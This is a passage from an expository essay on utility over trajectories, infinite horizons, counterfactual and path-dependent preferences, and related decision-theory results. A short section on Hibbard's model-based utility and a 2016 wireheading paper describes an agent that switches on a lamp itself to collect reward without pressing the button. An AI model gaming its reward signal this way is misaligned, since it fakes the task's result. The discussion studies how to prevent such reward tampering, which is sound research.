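Several planners from 2025 and 2026 also evaluate complete or extended trajectories. *WorldPlanner* (2025) searches with a learned model that predicts what a camera will see after each action. It runs several simulations from each new point and chooses the plan with the best average. It considers only plans whose final point the search has visited often enough, so a few lucky simulations are less likely to determine the choice.

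*Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning* (2025) describes a tree search in which each node is a section of a plan rather than a single state. The planner quickly fills in the rest of the trajectory and scores the whole trajectory. *TreeIRL* (2025), a planner for self-driving cars, uses tree search to propose several trajectories and a learned scoring system to select the one that looks most like human driving.

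*HyperMCTS*, a planner for language-model agents from September 2026, addresses the inefficiency of keeping every history separate. In one example, an agent chooses the same three products in different orders, and each order is a different branch of the search tree. The planner keeps these branches apart, since the order may matter, but links trajectories that share choices so that results from one branch can guide the search in another.

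A plan's expected utility is the average score of the trajectories it could produce, weighted by their probabilities. The ideal objective in *HyperMCTS* is instead to find the feasible trajectory with the highest score. This is the right aim if the agent can ensure that the chosen trajectory happens. Otherwise, it can favour a plan with only a small chance of a very good trajectory. Suppose one plan has a 1 per cent chance of a trajectory worth 100 and otherwise leads to one worth 0, while another plan always leads to one worth 10. The first plan contains the best trajectory, but its expected utility is only 1, compared with 10 for the second.

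### What the averaging presupposes

Averaging accounts for uncertainty about which path will occur, but it doesn't determine how much each path is worth. The agent therefore needs a utility for every path with positive probability, including paths on which its models stop making predictions.

Wyeth and Hutter examine this problem for agents like AIXI, whose models may assign probabilities to the next observation that add up to less than 1. Suppose the traveller books New York after Washington, and the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to reaching New York and 0.1 to reaching Boston, but leaves the remaining 0.1 unassigned. We could interpret this gap as the chance that the journey ends at the junction. The traveller then needs a utility for ending there. If that utility is 3, the plan is worth 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.3.

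We could also interpret the gap as ignorance about where the train will go. The value of the plan is then between 8, if the missing cases all lead to Boston, and 9, if they all lead to New York. Wyeth and Hutter propose using the Choquet integral, a method of averaging for incomplete probabilities, which here gives the lower value, 8. They know of no strong argument that such gaps usually correspond to a real chance that the agent will stop existing.

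The formula also assumes that a path's utility doesn't depend on what might have happened on other paths. An agent that cares about the paths it didn't take may value the same path differently under two policies, and u(path) can't represent that difference.

Finally, a single evaluator has to score all the paths. The passenger who comes to want Boston after a conversation on the train could simulate that change in advance and estimate how likely it is. But before they can average the scores, they have to decide whether to score that path by what they want now or by what they would want when they arrived.

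## What happens when the paths have no end?

Some paths never end. A robot may have no set lifetime, and a goal such as keeping a species alive is never complete. Utility then depends on the whole endless sequence of states, but a simulation has to stop after a finite number of steps, so it covers only the beginning.

### When it is safe to stop

Stopping early does little harm if the missing part of the path can't change the utility much. Continuity makes this condition precise. A utility over endless paths is continuous if, for any path and any margin of error ε, there is a number n such that every path with the same first n steps has a utility within ε of the original path's.

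That number might differ from path to path, making it hard to choose a cut-off in advance. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, point out that a single cut-off works for all paths if there are finitely many states and actions. To see why, suppose no cut-off worked. Then for every length, some beginning of that length would have continuations that still differed in utility by more than ε. The same would be true of every shorter part of that beginning, so these beginnings would form a tree with branches of every length. Since only finitely many branches leave each point, at least one branch would go on forever, and utility would not be continuous at that endless path.

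Discounted rewards are the standard example of a continuous utility. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. After *n* steps, the remaining rewards can add at most

0.9ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ + … = 0.9ⁿ / (1 − 0.9) = 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

After 44 steps, the missing rewards are worth at most about 0.097. A planner that stops there and counts them as 0 undervalues each policy by at most that amount, so the policy that looks best is at most 0.097 worse than the true best. More patient agents have to look much further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes 688 steps to bring the value of the missing rewards under 0.1.

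Continuous utilities can still depend on the path. Suppose the traveller makes a new journey every day forever and earns 1 each day the journey ends in the right city for where it started. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the rewards after the first *n* days can still add at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ to the total. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of bound for reward machines.

They also prove that an agent can learn to pursue any continuous goal by trial and error. The number of samples that is enough depends only on the numbers of states and actions and on the margin of error and chance of failure, which can be any the user chooses to accept. Their method is to choose a cut-off, treat every possible history up to that point as a separate state, and give a single reward at the end. The number of samples may be enormous, since their definition of learnability doesn't limit how fast it grows.

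### The button that is never pressed

Suppose an agent can press a button once, on any day it likes. A press on day *t* is worth 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 1/*t*), so the value rises slightly with each day the agent waits. Never pressing the button is worth 0.

| Day of the press | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.099 |
| Never | 0 |

There is no best policy, because pressing tomorrow is always better than pressing today, but an agent that waits every day gets 0. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, since the average is still below 1.1, which later presses approach but never reach. Wyeth and Hutter give a similar example, in which the first press earns 1 − 1/*t*.

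A planner that simulates 30 days at a time has to decide what an unfinished path is worth. If it values a path without a press at 0, the best plan is to press on day 30, which is worth about 1.097. An agent that carries out this plan does well. But if the agent makes a new 30-day plan every morning, the planned press is always 29 days away, so it never presses. If the planner instead values an unfinished path at 1.1, because the agent may still press the button much later, waiting looks best from the start. Simulating more days doesn't solve either problem.

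The calculation fails because utility is not continuous. A path on which the agent first presses the button on day 1,001 is the same for the first thousand days as the path on which it never presses, yet their utilities differ by more than 1. The same is true for any number of days, so no cut-off makes the possible error small.

Continuity also guarantees that a best policy exists if there are finitely many actions and observations at each step. In that case, any sequence of better and better policies contains a subsequence in which the choice after each history eventually stops changing. These final choices make up a limit policy, and with a continuous utility, the values of the policies in the subsequence approach its value. Without continuity, this can fail. The values of the policies "press on day 1", "press on day 2" and so on approach 1.1, but their limit policy is "never press", which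 is worth 0.

Several changes to the utility would give the agent a best policy:

- If never pressing were worth 1.1, utility would be continuous and never pressing would be best.
- If each day of delay also reduced the value of a press by 1 per cent, utility would be continuous too. Pressing on day 2 would be worth 1.040, on day 3 1.045 and on day 4 1.043, so the agent should press on day 3.
- If there were no bonus for waiting, utility would still be discontinuous, but pressing today would be as good as anything else. A discontinuous utility can therefore have a best policy, although nothing guarantees it.

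Continuity in this sense is different from the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. An agent that maximises the expected value of the utilities in the table satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms whenever it compares two lotteries. Its difficulty is that it has infinitely many options and none is best.

Discontinuous goals can also be impossible to learn reliably. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that, for goals written in linear temporal logic, a learning guarantee like the one above is possible if and only if the goal has a finite horizon.

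Suppose an agent wants a door to open eventually and can pull either of two levers. Each pull of the good lever has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the door, and each pull of the bad lever has the same chance of locking it forever. An agent that always pulls the good lever is certain to open the door eventually, while one that always pulls the bad lever never will. But 10,000 trial pulls have a 99 per cent chance of showing no effect from either lever. More trials would help here, but for any fixed number of trials, the chance per pull could be so small that they would probably reveal nothing. If the agent discounted success by a factor of 0.9 per step, the choice of lever would change its expected utility by only about 0.00001, so it could safely ignore the difference.

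### Must a program be able to evaluate every path?

One response to the button example is to rule out such preferences. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues that this would be too restrictive. He criticises a view he calls reductive utility, in which utility is a function of complete physical descriptions of the world and a program can calculate it as accurately as we like.

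Any utility that a program can calculate in this way is continuous. The program has read only a finite part of the path when it prints its answer. If the answer is accurate to within ε, two paths that agree on that part can differ in utility by at most 2ε. In Demski's version of the button example, pressing is worth 10 on any day and never pressing is worth −10. A program could search the path for the day of the press, but if the button is never pressed, the search never ends.

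Yang and colleagues note that a program can also find a safe cut-off if the utility is computable. But a utility can be continuous without being computable. Suppose pressing a button on day *t* adds 2⁻ᵗ to the utility if the *t*-th computer program eventually halts, and adds nothing otherwise. Everything after day *n* adds at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the utility is continuous. However, no program can compute it, because no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts.

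Demski prefers a framework developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In it, the agent assigns values directly to events, such as "I press the button on Tuesday" or "I press the button some day", so it doesn't need to evaluate complete paths. These values have to be consistent, so if two events can't both happen, the value of "one or the other" must be the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities.

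Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.25 to never pressing the button, 0.375 to pressing it on day 1, and half as much to each day as to the day before. With Demski's utilities of 10 and −10, it can update its expectation as the days pass:

| Days without a press | Probability of never pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.57 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.73 | −4.5 |

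A simple formula gives all these numbers, even though no program can calculate the utility of every path. Pressing the button immediately is worth 10, so the agent would do that.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that discontinuous utilities are poorly motivated and may leave an agent without a best policy. Demski answered that he wants the theory to cover every coherent preference, in case some human preferences are discontinuous. An agent without a best policy could try to limit its loss instead. In the bonus example, no policy can reach 1.1, but an agent that presses on day 100 gets within 0.001 of it.

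The strength of Kosoy's objection depends on the goal. People who want something to happen eventually usually also want it to happen soon, and discounting for delay can make their utility continuous. This reasoning is less convincing for someone who wants a species never to die out. If survival forever is worth 1 and extinction at any date is worth 0, utility is discontinuous. Discounting would make it continuous, but only by treating extinction in the distant future as almost harmless, which this person may reject.

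Kosoy also doubts that evaluating events avoids the computational problem. In her example, coin flips determine a random computer program at the beginning of time, and the button goes down on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. A program that halts within *n* steps can have read at most *n* coin flips. The distribution over sequences is therefore computable, because we can list all 2ⁿ possible results of those flips, run each program for *n* steps, and calculate the exact probability of anything that might happen in the first *n* days.

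But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program ever halts, known as Chaitin's constant or Ω, which is uncomputable. If we knew the first *n* binary digits of Ω, we could run all programs side by side until those that had halted accounted for at least that much probability. Any program of *n* bits or fewer that was still running would never halt, because halting would add enough probability to push the total above Ω. An algorithm that computed Ω would therefore let us tell whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

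Waiting for more evidence doesn't help the agent. Let *p*ₙ be the probability that the button goes down within the first *n* days, which we can calculate. If it has not gone down by then, the probability that it ever will is

(Ω − *p*ₙ) / (1 − *p*ₙ).

If a program could calculate this conditional probability, we could use it to work out Ω, so the conditional probability is uncomputable as well. The agent can't calculate the expected utility of waiting, even though it can calculate the probability of every finite sequence of days.

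In reply to another commenter, Demski noted that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework doesn't require the probability of "some day" to equal the sum of the probabilities for each day. An agent could not enforce that rule by adjusting a finite number of its beliefs. It may therefore assign "some day" a probability that it can compute, even if the sum is Ω. But its expectation may then be wrong in a way that no finite amount of evidence reveals.

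Demski would like to develop his view using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, but he acknowledges that it has a related problem. If waiting brings a benefit, an agent using this method could put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually press it. He regards this as a possible AI alignment problem and doesn't claim to have solved it.

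### Utility over histories in universal agents

AIXI plans with a mixture of possible environments and maximises discounted rewards over an endless history of actions and observations. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) assume bounded rewards, discount weights with a finite sum, and finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. They note that a best policy then exists in every environment they consider. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy also exists for their version of AIXI if its utility over histories is continuous and non-negative.

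When some of the agent's models stop making predictions, its choice can depend on whether it interprets this as death or as ignorance. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky one with a reward of 2. Each risky action has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives the reward. Successive rewards have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the agent interprets the end of the interaction as death, always choosing the risky action is worth ⅔.

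If the agent instead interprets it as ignorance and uses the Choquet integral, it assumes the lowest possible reward, 1, from then on. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, which makes it better than the safe action.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard bases utility on a model that the agent learns. The agent looks for the model that is most probable given its history *h*, with a higher prior probability for shorter models. Its utility depends on the model's internal states as well as on what it has done and observed. Since it can't be sure which sequence of internal states *z* has occurred, it averages over the possibilities:

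u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, model) × u(*h*, *z*).

Model-based utility is meant to stop the agent from deceiving itself. Suppose a lamp lights up when someone presses a button, but the agent can also switch on the lamp directly. If the agent's utility is 1 whenever it observes a lit lamp, it can get full utility without pressing the button. With a model-based utility, the agent has to estimate how likely it is that the button is down. If it has just switched on the lamp itself and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the button is down, its utility is 0.1.

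*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that an agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world, not on its own distorted observations. Hibbard considers his own functions different in spirit from that paper's.

The agent's utility depends on its whole history because its model does, so the same lit lamp can be worth more after one history than after another. The designer must also specify the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as a person's name and photograph, which an algorithm matches to parts of the model. He considers a model-based utility impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment.

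No known algorithm always finds the most probable model, but practical methods can find a good one. Hibbard proves that the utility of a finite history is computable if a program can find a suitable finite model, even an approximate one, and the matching algorithm always halts. This does not by itself solve the problem of endless paths, because the agent still maximises a weighted sum of utilities over future times, and cutting that sum off is safe only if the weights shrink fast enough.

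AIXI is much harder to compute. Leike and Hutter ask whether agents are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce answers that get closer and closer to the right one, even if we never know how close they are. AIXI as originally defined is not limit computable. One obstacle is that the agent may have to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. Another is that the original definition of value assumes that the interaction will never end.

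With a different definition of value, an agent that accepts any policy within ε of the best is limit computable. An ordinary program can find such a policy if the agent already knows its environment and the environment never stops producing observations. Rewards are discounted in both cases, so the extra difficulty comes from AIXI's uncertainty over an enormous class of possible environments.

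## Can utility depend on branches that were not taken?

Some agents care about what might have happened as well as what did, so averaging a fixed utility for each path doesn't capture their preferences. For example, they may want a decision to have been fair, or regret an option they turned down.

### Machina's mother

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either.

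If we describe an outcome only by who gets the treat, no utility function represents her preferences. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which can't be higher than both.

She violates the independence axiom. Suppose she slightly favours Abigail over Benjamin but still prefers the coin toss to giving Abigail the treat. Mixing each sure outcome with an even chance that Abigail gets the treat leaves "Abigail" unchanged and turns "Benjamin" into the coin toss. Since she prefers "Abigail" to "Benjamin", independence requires her to prefer "Abigail" to the toss, but she prefers the toss.

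The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi's utilitarianism. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain the preference by suggesting that chances have diminishing value, so that a 50% chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat itself. For example, if a chance *p* of the treat is worth √*p* to a child, giving the treat to Abigail is worth 1 + 0 = 1, while the toss is worth √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. They think it is rational, but not required, to value chances this way.

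We can restore expected utility by adding the toss to the description of the outcome:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Abigail gets the treat without a toss | 10 |
| Benjamin gets the treat without a toss | 10 |
| Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss | 12 |
| Benjamin gets the treat after a fair toss | 12 |

The toss is now worth 12, and giving the treat away without a toss is worth 10. The new description also explains why the mother tosses only once. In Machina's story, the losing child asks for another toss because the mother prefers a toss to giving the treat to the other child. But the other child has already won a fair toss, and giving the treat to the winner of a fair toss is worth 12.

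So far the mother resembles the traveller, because the toss is an event on the path. But suppose the coin has two heads. The visible events are the same as when a fair coin lands heads and Abigail gets the treat, but the mother would object because Benjamin never had a chance. To represent her preferences, we must either include the chances in the description of the state or let utility depend on the whole branching tree.

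### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond offers a reason to ignore branches that the agent can no longer reach. He first published the argument in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates it for decision trees with known probabilities. It has three premises:

1. The agent has at least one acceptable option at every choice in every finite decision tree, whatever consequences stand at the ends of its branches.
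2. What is acceptable at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree that follows. The agent chooses as if that part were the whole problem.
3. Only consequences matter. If two trees offer the same lotteries over consequences, the agent's acceptable choices lead to the same lotteries in both.

These premises imply independence. Suppose the agent chooses A over B when those are the only options. In a larger tree, it gets to choose between A and B with probability *p*, and otherwise it gets C. By the second premise, it still chooses A if it reaches the choice. Its plan therefore amounts to a mixture of A and C, although it could have had the same mixture of B and C. By the third premise, it must also choose the first mixture when choosing directly between the two.

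They also rule out cycles. Suppose the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If all three are available at once, at least one must be acceptable, say A. We can offer the same three options in two steps, where the agent either takes B or goes on to choose between A and C. At the second step it would choose C, so it never ends up with A, although the consequences on offer are the same. Similar trees exclude B and C. Hammond proves that the agent must have a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If its choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, it maximises expected utility.

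The mother can't satisfy all three premises if consequences state only who gets the treat. Suppose that Benjamin gets the treat on tails, but on heads she can either give it to Abigail or toss again. If she ignores the tails branch, which did not occur, she faces a choice between giving Abigail the treat and tossing a coin for it, so she tosses again. This gives Abigail a 25 per cent chance overall and Benjamin 75 per cent. At the start, she would have rejected that lottery in favour of equal chances.

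Hammond later developed a related test, which he calls prerationality. Preferences pass it if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. Roughly, this principle requires an agent who would prefer one option whatever happens to prefer it before knowing what will happen.

### Machina's reply

Machina rejects the second premise. He argues that a risk the agent has already borne may still affect its preferences, even if the bad result never came, just as past consumption can. For example, someone who had curry for lunch may not want it for dinner.

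On this view, the mother continues to evaluate the whole tree after the coin lands. If the coin shows heads, giving the treat to Abigail completes a plan that gave each child an equal chance, while tossing again would complete a plan that favoured Benjamin. She therefore gives the treat to Abigail, as she intended, and is dynamically consistent.

Bradley and Stefánsson reach a similar conclusion about people who value chances for their own sake. They argue that such people can choose consistently over time and can have good reason to reject the rule that only what may still happen matters.

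Machina's approach requires the state to record more than it does in the traveller's case. Two mothers may have the same treat, the same children and the same options, but act differently because only one of them has already tossed a coin. The augmented state must therefore include past risks that did not materialise. It may also have to include what the mother would have done if the coin had landed the other way, because the toss was not fair if she would have given Abigail the treat even on tails.

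Machina's approach, which uses the mother's preferences over the whole tree, also leaves it unclear how far back the tree should go. If Benjamin lost a toss last week, she might think that he has already had his chance, that he deserves better odds today, or that the earlier toss is irrelevant.

Hammond responds to examples like this by including everything relevant in the consequences. In his decision trees, a consequence can summarise the entire history of a path, so the traveller poses no problem for him. He thinks many critics overlook how adaptable the theory becomes once we describe consequences more fully. The mother can ignore past branches if the consequence she faces includes "after a fair toss".

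This answer, however, raises a problem for his first premise. The proof combines consequences freely in new trees, including trees with no chance events. But "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" can't be the result of a tree with no toss. If we exclude such trees as logically impossible, we need to check that enough trees remain for the proof. If we include them, the agent must rank options it could never face.

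### Which differences may count?

Another problem with freely redescribing outcomes is that the axioms would then exclude no behaviour. Whenever an agent seemed to violate an axiom, we could find some difference between the outcomes and redescribe them so that the agent satisfied it.

The philosopher John Broome discusses a man called Maurice. If Maurice can go to Rome or go mountaineering, he chooses Rome, because mountains frighten him. If he can go to Rome or stay at home, he stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. But if he can stay at home or go mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle.

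Maurice can reply that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down the mountains, but not if Rome was the only alternative. If we count these as different outcomes, his preferences can be transitive. But someone with no such reason could defend intransitive preferences in the same way, by distinguishing "home when Rome was available" from "home when the mountains were available".

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Fairness is plausibly such a difference, so the mother may distinguish between a treat that a child won in a fair toss and one that she gave without a toss. Maurice's defence depends on whether it is rational to care about turning down the mountains. If it isn't, he has to treat both ways of staying at home as the same outcome, and his preferences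 really are cyclic.

With the restriction, the axioms again rule out some preferences, but applying them now requires a view about which preferences are rational. This is a drawback for people who hoped that decision theory could test preferences for consistency without judging their content. Maurice must also compare staying at home after turning down the mountains with staying at home without having turned them down, and no choice could offer him both. This raises the same doubt about completeness as the traveller's comparison of journeys from different cities.

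### Utilities that include what would have happened

Suppose a doctor gives a patient an experimental drug and the patient dies. Many people consider this worse if the patient would have survived with the standard treatment. A utility that depends only on the treatment and its result can't represent this view, but a counterfactual utility can, because it depends on the result each option would have produced. Statisticians call these results potential outcomes.

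Gelman and Mikhaeil criticised such utilities in 2025 with an example based on Russian roulette. A player must choose between a 1 in 6 and a 1 in 7 chance of death. The utility is 1 if the player chooses the first option and survives when the second would have been fatal. It is 0.5 if the player chooses the second and survives when the first would have been fatal. Otherwise it is 0. If the two results are independent, there are four cases:

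| First option (1 in 6) | Second option (1 in 7) | Probability | Utility of first | Utility of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| survive | survive | 30/42 | 0 | 0 |
| survive | die | 5/42 | 1 | 0 |
| die | survive | 6/42 | 0 | 0.5 |
| die | die | 1/42 | 0 | 0 |

The first option is worth 5/42 and the second 3/42, so the player should choose the first, which is more likely to kill them. Gelman and Mikhaeil concluded that counterfactual utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and can lead to nonsensical choices.

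Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that a choice based on the same numbers can make sense in another setting. Suppose a judge can release an arrested person, who then has a 5/6 chance of avoiding a new arrest, or impose cash bail, which raises the chance to 6/7. Bail prevents slightly more arrests than it causes. But the judge may care more about harm the court causes by intervening than about harm the court fails to prevent, and so may choose release.

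The main theorem applies the four axioms to a larger set of outcomes, each of which specifies the decision and all the potential outcomes. The original von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then applies directly, so an agent that maximises expected counterfactual utility satisfies all four axioms. An extra axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to what would have happened under the rejected options, which reduces the counterfactual utility to an ordinary utility of the decision and its actual result.

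The theorem doesn't make preferences among actual results coherent. Koch and colleagues show this with three lotteries, each of which gives one of three numbers with equal probability:

| Lottery | Possible results |
|---|---|
| *a* | 2, 4, 9 |
| *b* | 1, 6, 8 |
| *c* | 3, 5, 7 |

Suppose an agent only wants to do better than it would have done with the other option. If the lotteries are independent, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each with probability 5/9. The agent's choices between pairs therefore form a cycle, although each lottery averages 5.

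There is no cycle with the larger set of outcomes, because choosing *a* when *b* is the alternative is a different item from choosing *a* when *c* is the alternative. The three winning choices are all worth 5/9 and the three losing ones are all worth 4/9. Maurice drew the same kind of distinction, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the agent has a good reason to draw it.

The cycle also disappears if the agent always considers all three lotteries, even when only two are available. For example, if its utility is the number of other lotteries that its chosen lottery would have beaten, each lottery has an expected utility of 5/9 + 4/9 = 1, so the agent is indifferent. In general, preferences formed this way are transitive, but they can depend on options that the agent can't choose.

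In one of the paper's examples, option *a* always pays 1, option *b* pays 1 half the time, and a third lottery is unavailable. The agent values *b* at its payment, but values *a* at 1 minus what the third lottery would have paid. If the third lottery pays 1 a quarter of the time, *a* is worth 0.75 and *b* is worth 0.5, so the agent prefers *a*. If it pays 1 three quarters of the time, *a* is worth 0.25 and the agent prefers *b*. Such preferences can also violate independence when treated as preferences among the lotteries alone.

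Regret can explain some common choices that violate independence in this way. Most people in a well-known experiment preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. If utility depends only on the money and winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000) and the second implies the opposite. But anyone who takes the first gamble and loses knows that they turned down a certain $3,000. Koch and colleagues show that a utility function with a strong enough penalty for regret produces both choices.

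Counterfactual utilities are harder to apply than ordinary ones because nobody sees what would have happened under the other option. In the roulette example, suppose that everyone who would survive the first option would also survive the second. The chances of survival are unchanged, but the first option can no longer save anyone whom the second would kill, so it is now worth 0. The second is worth 0.5 × 1/42, or about 0.012, so the recommendation reverses. We can't determine which assumption is right from the survival rates for each option.

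We can avoid this problem if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. We can then calculate the expected utility from data on each option. Koch and Imai proved in 2025 that no other counterfactual utility allows this in every population. But with only two options, a utility of this kind always recommends the same policies as some ordinary utility. So if a judge choosing between bail and release uses a counterfactual utility whose recommendations no ordinary utility would match, ordinary data aren't guaranteed to determine its expected value.

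Gelman and Mikhaeil suggested replacing each potential outcome with its probability before calculating the utility. This favours the second roulette option, since 6/7 is greater than 5/6. Koch and colleagues object that the result depends on how we write the formula. Writing "the first option kills and the second doesn't" as a comparison of two probabilities favours the second option, while writing it as a product of probabilities favours the first, even though both formulas agree whenever the results are certain. Koch and colleagues also show that the method can violate independence, even with the larger set of outcomes.

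### An assumption behind payoffs in games

Game theorists usually assign a utility to each endpoint of a game tree, so they assume that players care only about what happens. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, considers a player who leaves during an argument with a friend, Barbara, and wants to slam the door only if Barbara would have started shouting had the player stayed. Because the player left, Barbara's response to the player staying is not among the actions taken. If we add that hypothetical response to the consequences, there are six possible consequences instead of four, and the player again cares only about consequences.

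Perea then asks whether a player who cares only about consequences must have a utility for each of them. Such a player ranks strategies, under any belief about the opponents, solely by the probabilities they give to the consequences. Every player who ranks strategies by the expected utility of their consequences meets this condition, but a player can meet it even if no utility function on the consequences produces their ranking.

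The missing assumption is that strengths of preference add up. If a player prefers *x* to *y* with strength 3 and *y* to *z* with strength 4, the player must prefer *x* to *z* with strength 7. Utilities of 7, 4 and 0 for *x*, *y* and *z* then represent these strengths. If the player preferred *x* to *z* with strength 5 instead, no three utilities would fit.

A player who cares only about the probabilities of consequences must satisfy this condition within each pair of strategies, but a utility function requires it across all strategies together. In Perea's example of the difference, there are three players who can't fully observe earlier moves. He proves that the difference disappears if the player has only two strategies, if everyone observes all past choices, or if there are only two players and they remember their own past moves and information. These results assume that expected utility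 represents the player's preferences over strategies and that no strategy is weakly dominated. A strategy is weakly dominated if another is at least as good under every belief and better under some.

### When the agent learns the result

The mother may also have a reason to avoid information, because if she learns how the coin will land before she decides to toss it, tossing it becomes a way of choosing a child. Bradley and Stefánsson note that people who prefer random choices can, in some circumstances, avoid information and care about when uncertainty ends.

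The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a theory of preferences about timing in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978). Suppose a fair coin determines whether an agent receives 0 or 1 the day after tomorrow. The agent can learn the result tomorrow or wait until the payment arrives, but it can't use the information in the meantime. Let *v* be its expected payment according to what it knows tomorrow, and let the present value be the average of *v*²:

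| When the agent learns the result | Possible values of *v* tomorrow | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 or 1, equally likely | (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5 |
| Late | 0.5 for certain | 0.5² = 0.25 |

The payments and their probabilities are the same, but the agent prefers to know early. If the present value were the average of √*v* instead, early information would still be worth 0.5, but late information would be worth about 0.71. With the plain average of *v*, timing would make no difference.

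Adding the agent's knowledge to each state doesn't turn this into an ordinary utility of paths. With late information, a probability *p* of winning has a present value of *p*². Suppose the agent tosses a coin today to decide whether that probability will be 0.25 or 0.75. This plan is worth (0.0625 + 0.5625)/2 = 0.3125, while a single late lottery with a probability of 0.5 is worth 0.25. Both plans lead to the same two paths, waiting and winning or waiting and losing, with the same probabilities. The description of each path would have to include the odds the agent faced while it waited to distinguish the two plans.

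Kreps and Porteus keep the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for risks that end at the same date, and require plans to be consistent over time. They drop the assumption that combining early and late risks into one lottery leaves their value unchanged. The agent can still plan by working backwards, because the present value depends only on the possible values tomorrow.

The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin introduced a widely used version of this idea in 1989. If *c* is present consumption and V′ is the value of the next period, the present value is

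V = ((1 − β)*c*^ρ + βM^ρ)^(1/ρ), where M = (E[V′^α])^(1/α).

Here β is the weight on the future and E is the probability-weighted average. M reduces the uncertain future to a single number, as in Haskell's formula for agents with memory. A lower α makes the agent more averse to risk, while a lower ρ makes it keener to spread consumption evenly over time. The usual sum of discounted utilities is the special case where α = ρ, which forces these two attitudes to match. The agent prefers to learn outcomes early if α is lower than ρ and late if α is higher.

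### Goals that take the whole process as input

Hedges and colleagues propose a more general way to describe goals. They represent a decision problem as a function *p* that gives the outcome *p*(*x*) of each action *x*. A goal is another function, which takes the whole of *p* and returns the acceptable actions. One such goal is utility maximisation, or argmax, which returns every action whose outcome has the highest utility.

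One of their examples is an agent that can drive to any of three beaches. One highway leads to the first beach, two lead to the second and three lead to the third. The agent likes the beaches equally but goes to the third because it has the most highways leading to it.

If two of the highways to the third beach close, the agent can still reach all three beaches, but it now chooses the second. Argmax can reproduce both choices only if the third beach has a higher utility than the second before the closure and a lower one afterwards. Giving a utility to each combination of highway and beach doesn't help. The one highway still open to the third beach was acceptable before the closure and isn't now, so the agent's choice depends on roads it doesn't take.

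The researchers explain this preference as a wish to avoid traffic jams. If that is the only reason, we could add the risk of a jam to the model and use ordinary expected utility, since spare roads would be useful when one is jammed. Another of their examples is a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. If the wines cost 20, 30 and 40, the diner chooses the one for 30, but if the one for 40 sells out, the diner chooses the one for 20. No fixed ranking of the wines produces both choices, and the diner may expect the wine for 30 to taste the same in both cases.

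In a third example, three judges choose between contestants A and B by majority, and one judge only wants to vote for the winner. If the other two vote for A, then A wins whatever this judge does, so *p*(A) = A and *p*(B) = A. This judge should vote for A, the only vote that matches its result. The goal returns the fixed points of *p*, the actions for which *p*(*x*) = *x*.

A utility that depends only on the winner can't represent the judge's goal, because both votes lead to the same winner. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) therefore distinguishes goals that specify good outcomes from goals that specify good actions. But a utility that depends on both the vote and the winner can represent the judge's goal, by assigning 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This utility depends on the path but not on branches that were not taken, whereas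 the choices of the driver and the diner do depend on such branches.

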